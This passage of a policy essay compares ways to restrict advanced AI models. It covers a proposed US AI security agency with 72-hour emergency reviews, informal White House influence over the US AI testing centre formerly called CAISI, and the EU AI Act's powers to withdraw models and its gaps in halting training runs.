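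In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) instead proposes a statutory AI security agency. The agency could start a 72-hour emergency review and impose a temporary restriction, and would then have 30 days to publish a written decision. Its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline. It could also use milder remedies, so a narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring. Rasser answers the objection that 72 hours is too short by saying that the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run.

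Rasser is too confident in arguing that such an agency could not be more open to capture than a system in which a rival's private call to a cabinet secretary can bring down a product. A new agency might come to depend on the same few companies, and since *Slaughter* the fixed terms Rasser proposes for its leaders would give them little legal protection. Public findings and short deadlines would survive a change of leadership better.

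Events at the existing AI testing centre show how political influence can work without a formal order. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, two anonymous former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money.

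More money would help the centre, which gets $10 million a year, less than two days of idle chips would cost at one large cluster. It has no permanent director, and its responsibilities are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that administration officials told the centre in June to stop publishing reviews of models while they carried out a new executive order. In August the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

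A President is entitled to direct a federal agency, so the reporting line is not improper in itself. But an informal one leaves no record, and voters cannot hold the President responsible for an instruction they never hear about. Inspectors would face the same influence if the centre employed them. Moving the stop power from the Secretary to an inspector would then do little to prevent favouritism unless the law also required the inspector's findings to go to a body outside the administration, such as a congressional committee or the agency's inspector general.

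### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission powers over the most capable models. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them.

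Lutnick had to adapt an export rule to withdraw a model, while the European Commission has a law written for that purpose. But the Commission's power, like Lutnick's, is held at the top. The experts it appoints can examine a model but cannot order anything.

The EU AI Act regulates training only indirectly. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can happen during the run. Developers of the riskiest models must also assess dangers that arise during development. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it does not list halting a run among the Commission's remedies. The Commission might argue that a pause is one of the measures it can require to reduce a risk. Its main leverage is the threat to keep the finished model out of Europe, but an American developer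 willing to give up European sales could finish the run anyway.
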